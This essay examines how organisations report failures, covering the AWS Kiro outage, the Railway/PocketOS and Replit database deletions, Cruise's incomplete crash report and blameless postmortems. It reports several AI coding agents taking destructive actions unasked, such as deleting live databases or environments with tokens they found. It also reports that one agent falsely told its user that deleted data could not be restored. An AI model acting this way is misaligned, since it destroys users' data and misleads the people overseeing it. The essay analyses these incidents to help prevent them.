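In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an interruption in a service that customers use to track their costs. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make the changes that caused it. The agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon both uses and sells Kiro, so it had to explain the failure as a deployer and as a vendor.

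| Who | Explanation | What it suggests changing |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who spoke anonymously | Engineers let the agent work without intervention, with an operator's permissions and no second approval | How much agents may do alone |
| Amazon as deployer | An engineer had broader permissions than expected | Access controls and review by colleagues |
| Amazon as vendor | Kiro asks for authorization by default, and any developer tool could have caused the same problem | How customers set the tool up |

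In its public reply, Amazon called the cause "user error" and "not AI". It described the event as extremely limited and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

The explanations are compatible. With narrower permissions, the agent could not have deleted anything, but an engineer with the same permissions would probably not have deleted the whole environment to solve the problem. The outage required both the loose permissions and the agent's decision, and the label "user error" covers only the permissions. According to the Financial Times, the engineers' employer also wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked whether they did.

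Amazon told the newspaper that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. But it would be unlikely to see such evidence if it recorded these cases as user error without noting the tool. If AI tools contributed to 10 of a hypothetical company's 40 outages, but staff mentioned the tools in only two, the company's records would show AI's share as 5% instead of 25%.

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week. A briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The newspaper had seen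 both versions of the note.

The deletion may have corrected a mistake, though it looks bad. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. In the incident that did involve a tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error, but added that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. Whether or not Amazon's account is right, engineers who knew about the deleted line could reasonably have concluded that their employer did not want incident reports to mention AI.

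Individual users sometimes blame themselves for an AI's mistakes. When the coding agent Claude Code erased the live database of a course website, the engineer Alexey Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied" on it and removed checks that should have prevented the deletion (Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). Jer Crane of PocketOS, who lost data in a similar way, blamed his suppliers instead.

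One of those suppliers was Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's database. Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), attributes the incident to a wider range of causes than Amazon's account does. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the database without being asked. The token gave access to the whole account, and Railway admits that its setup process did not make the options for narrower access obvious. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so customers could undo them, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted data immediately.

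Railway recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to the interface. The delay works whether the next deletion comes from a careless person or a confused agent, so Railway didn't need to settle who was to blame before adding it. The company had its own reputation to protect and placed some of the responsibility on the agent and the token, but it also changed the part it controlled.

### Cruise and the crash report

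An organization can know all about a failure and still leave it out of what it tells the authorities. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that also developed the car's software. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

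Cruise met officials the next day and sent a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The report described the collision but not the dragging. A follow-up report ten days after the crash also left out the dragging.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out why, and published the firm's report in January 2024. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings on 3 October. Staff had tried to show officials the full video and let them draw their own conclusions, but connection problems disrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody pointed out the dragging. Executives were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed the Cruise car for the original collision. The lawyers criticized poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not conclude that Cruise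 had deliberately misled anyone.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000, on top of the $1.5 million it had already agreed to pay NHTSA. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the company's chief executive had resigned, and it had dismissed nine other executives. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

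By the formula for counting reports, nearly everything inside Cruise worked. People noticed the failure, judged it important and told their superiors within hours. A learning-oriented climate among the engineers would not have added the missing sentence to the report, because the people who dealt with regulators already knew the facts. Because so many people knew, each may also have assumed that someone else had told the officials, though this is a guess.

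NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. In June 2025 it relaxed the rules. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report automated vehicles' minor crashes that cause less than $1,000 of property damage. The extra time should make first reports more accurate when the facts are unclear. It would not have helped with Cruise, which had the facts on the first day but left them out of its reports on both the first and tenth days. Because of the new threshold, a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 is not by itself a sign that cars are safer.

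### The blameless postmortem

Software companies have a routine for examining failures without looking for a culprit. John Allspaw described it at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012, and Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* made it widely known. Details vary, but a blameless postmortem usually goes like this:

1. The company decides in advance which events require one, such as any loss of data or an outage above a certain length. Nobody has to accuse a colleague to start the process.
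2. When the service is running again, someone assembles a timeline from logs and messages.
3. The people involved add what they saw, what they expected and what they did. The company promises not to punish them for what they say.
4. The group works out why each action seemed reasonable at the time. If an engineer deleted the wrong database, they might find that two databases had almost the same name.
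5. They agree on repairs, and give each one an owner and a deadline.
6. Experienced engineers who were not involved review the document, and the company shares it with other teams.

The fourth step affects later reports the most. If a company concludes that the engineer was careless, it has nothing to fix except the engineer, and other employees learn what to expect if they admit a mistake. Concluding that the names were too similar leads the company to make a change that protects the next person. As in just culture, the promise in the third step has limits, and a company can still deal with sabotage separately.

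Amazon has its own postmortem process, called Correction of Error, and wrote an internal postmortem on the December outage. That document may have blamed no one. But employees also read the press, and a company that examines the system in private while announcing "user error" in public sends them conflicting messages about how it treats mistakes.

The evidence that postmortems work is mostly indirect. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples from studies of debriefs, in which people discuss a recent task or event to learn from it. Debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average compared with control groups. However, these were not software postmortems, and many followed training exercises, where nobody's job was at stake.

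Surveys by DORA, a software research programme, have found that teams with more trusting, less punitive cultures report better results. As with the managers van Dyck and colleagues studied, the same people often rate both the culture and the performance. Nobody seems to have assigned some teams to blameless postmortems and others to ordinary ones, then counted hidden failures in both.

### When an AI agent took the action

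A postmortem depends on asking people why they did something, which works poorly with an AI agent. After PocketOS lost its database, the agent involved wrote that it had "violated every principle" it was given, a line that made headlines. After a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, it admitted to "panicking", as Fortune (2025) reported. It also wrongly told its user, Jason Lemkin, that the data could not be restored. A model produces such explanations when asked, after the event, and they may not describe what led to the action. Investigators can use them as clues but should check them against the logs.

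Logs of an agent's work therefore have to record more than logs of a person's work. Investigators need the instructions, the files and web pages the agent read, each command it ran, its permissions and the exact version of the model. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current agents may not keep enough of this information to reconstruct an incident. If a company starts saving these records only after its first accident, it won't have them when it investigates that accident.

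Investigators can put an AI agent back in the same situation many times, which they can't do with an engineer. They copy the environment, disconnect the copy from real systems, and count how often the agent repeats the harmful action. A few runs without a repeat prove little. If the agent has a probability p of deleting a database on each run, the chance of seeing no deletions in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 100 runs without a deletion still allow a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, an agent that did the job 1,000 times a month could delete about 30 databases a month. If the vendor updates the model, investigators have to start the tests again.

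Another difference, according to Abdelwahab, is that a person who realizes something has gone wrong usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make the damage worse while trying to fix it. Telling the agent to be more careful next time is a weak fix, like telling a tired nurse to concentrate. Stronger fixes limit what the agent can access, require a person's approval for deletions, and make deletions reversible. If approval requests are too frequent for people to read, requiring approval only gives the company someone new to blame.

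The fourth step should still examine people's decisions, because somebody gave the agent its permissions and decided that it could work unsupervised. Those decisions probably seemed reasonable too, perhaps because the broad token was the easiest to create or because managers wanted more work done with AI. Blaming the AI can hide these choices, just as blaming user error hides the agent's part. An incident form with separate entries for what the agent did, who authorized it and which safeguards were missing would record both.

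An organization that uses an AI model usually can't fix the model itself, so its list of repairs should also include reporting the failure to the vendor and, if a different company developed the model, to that company too.
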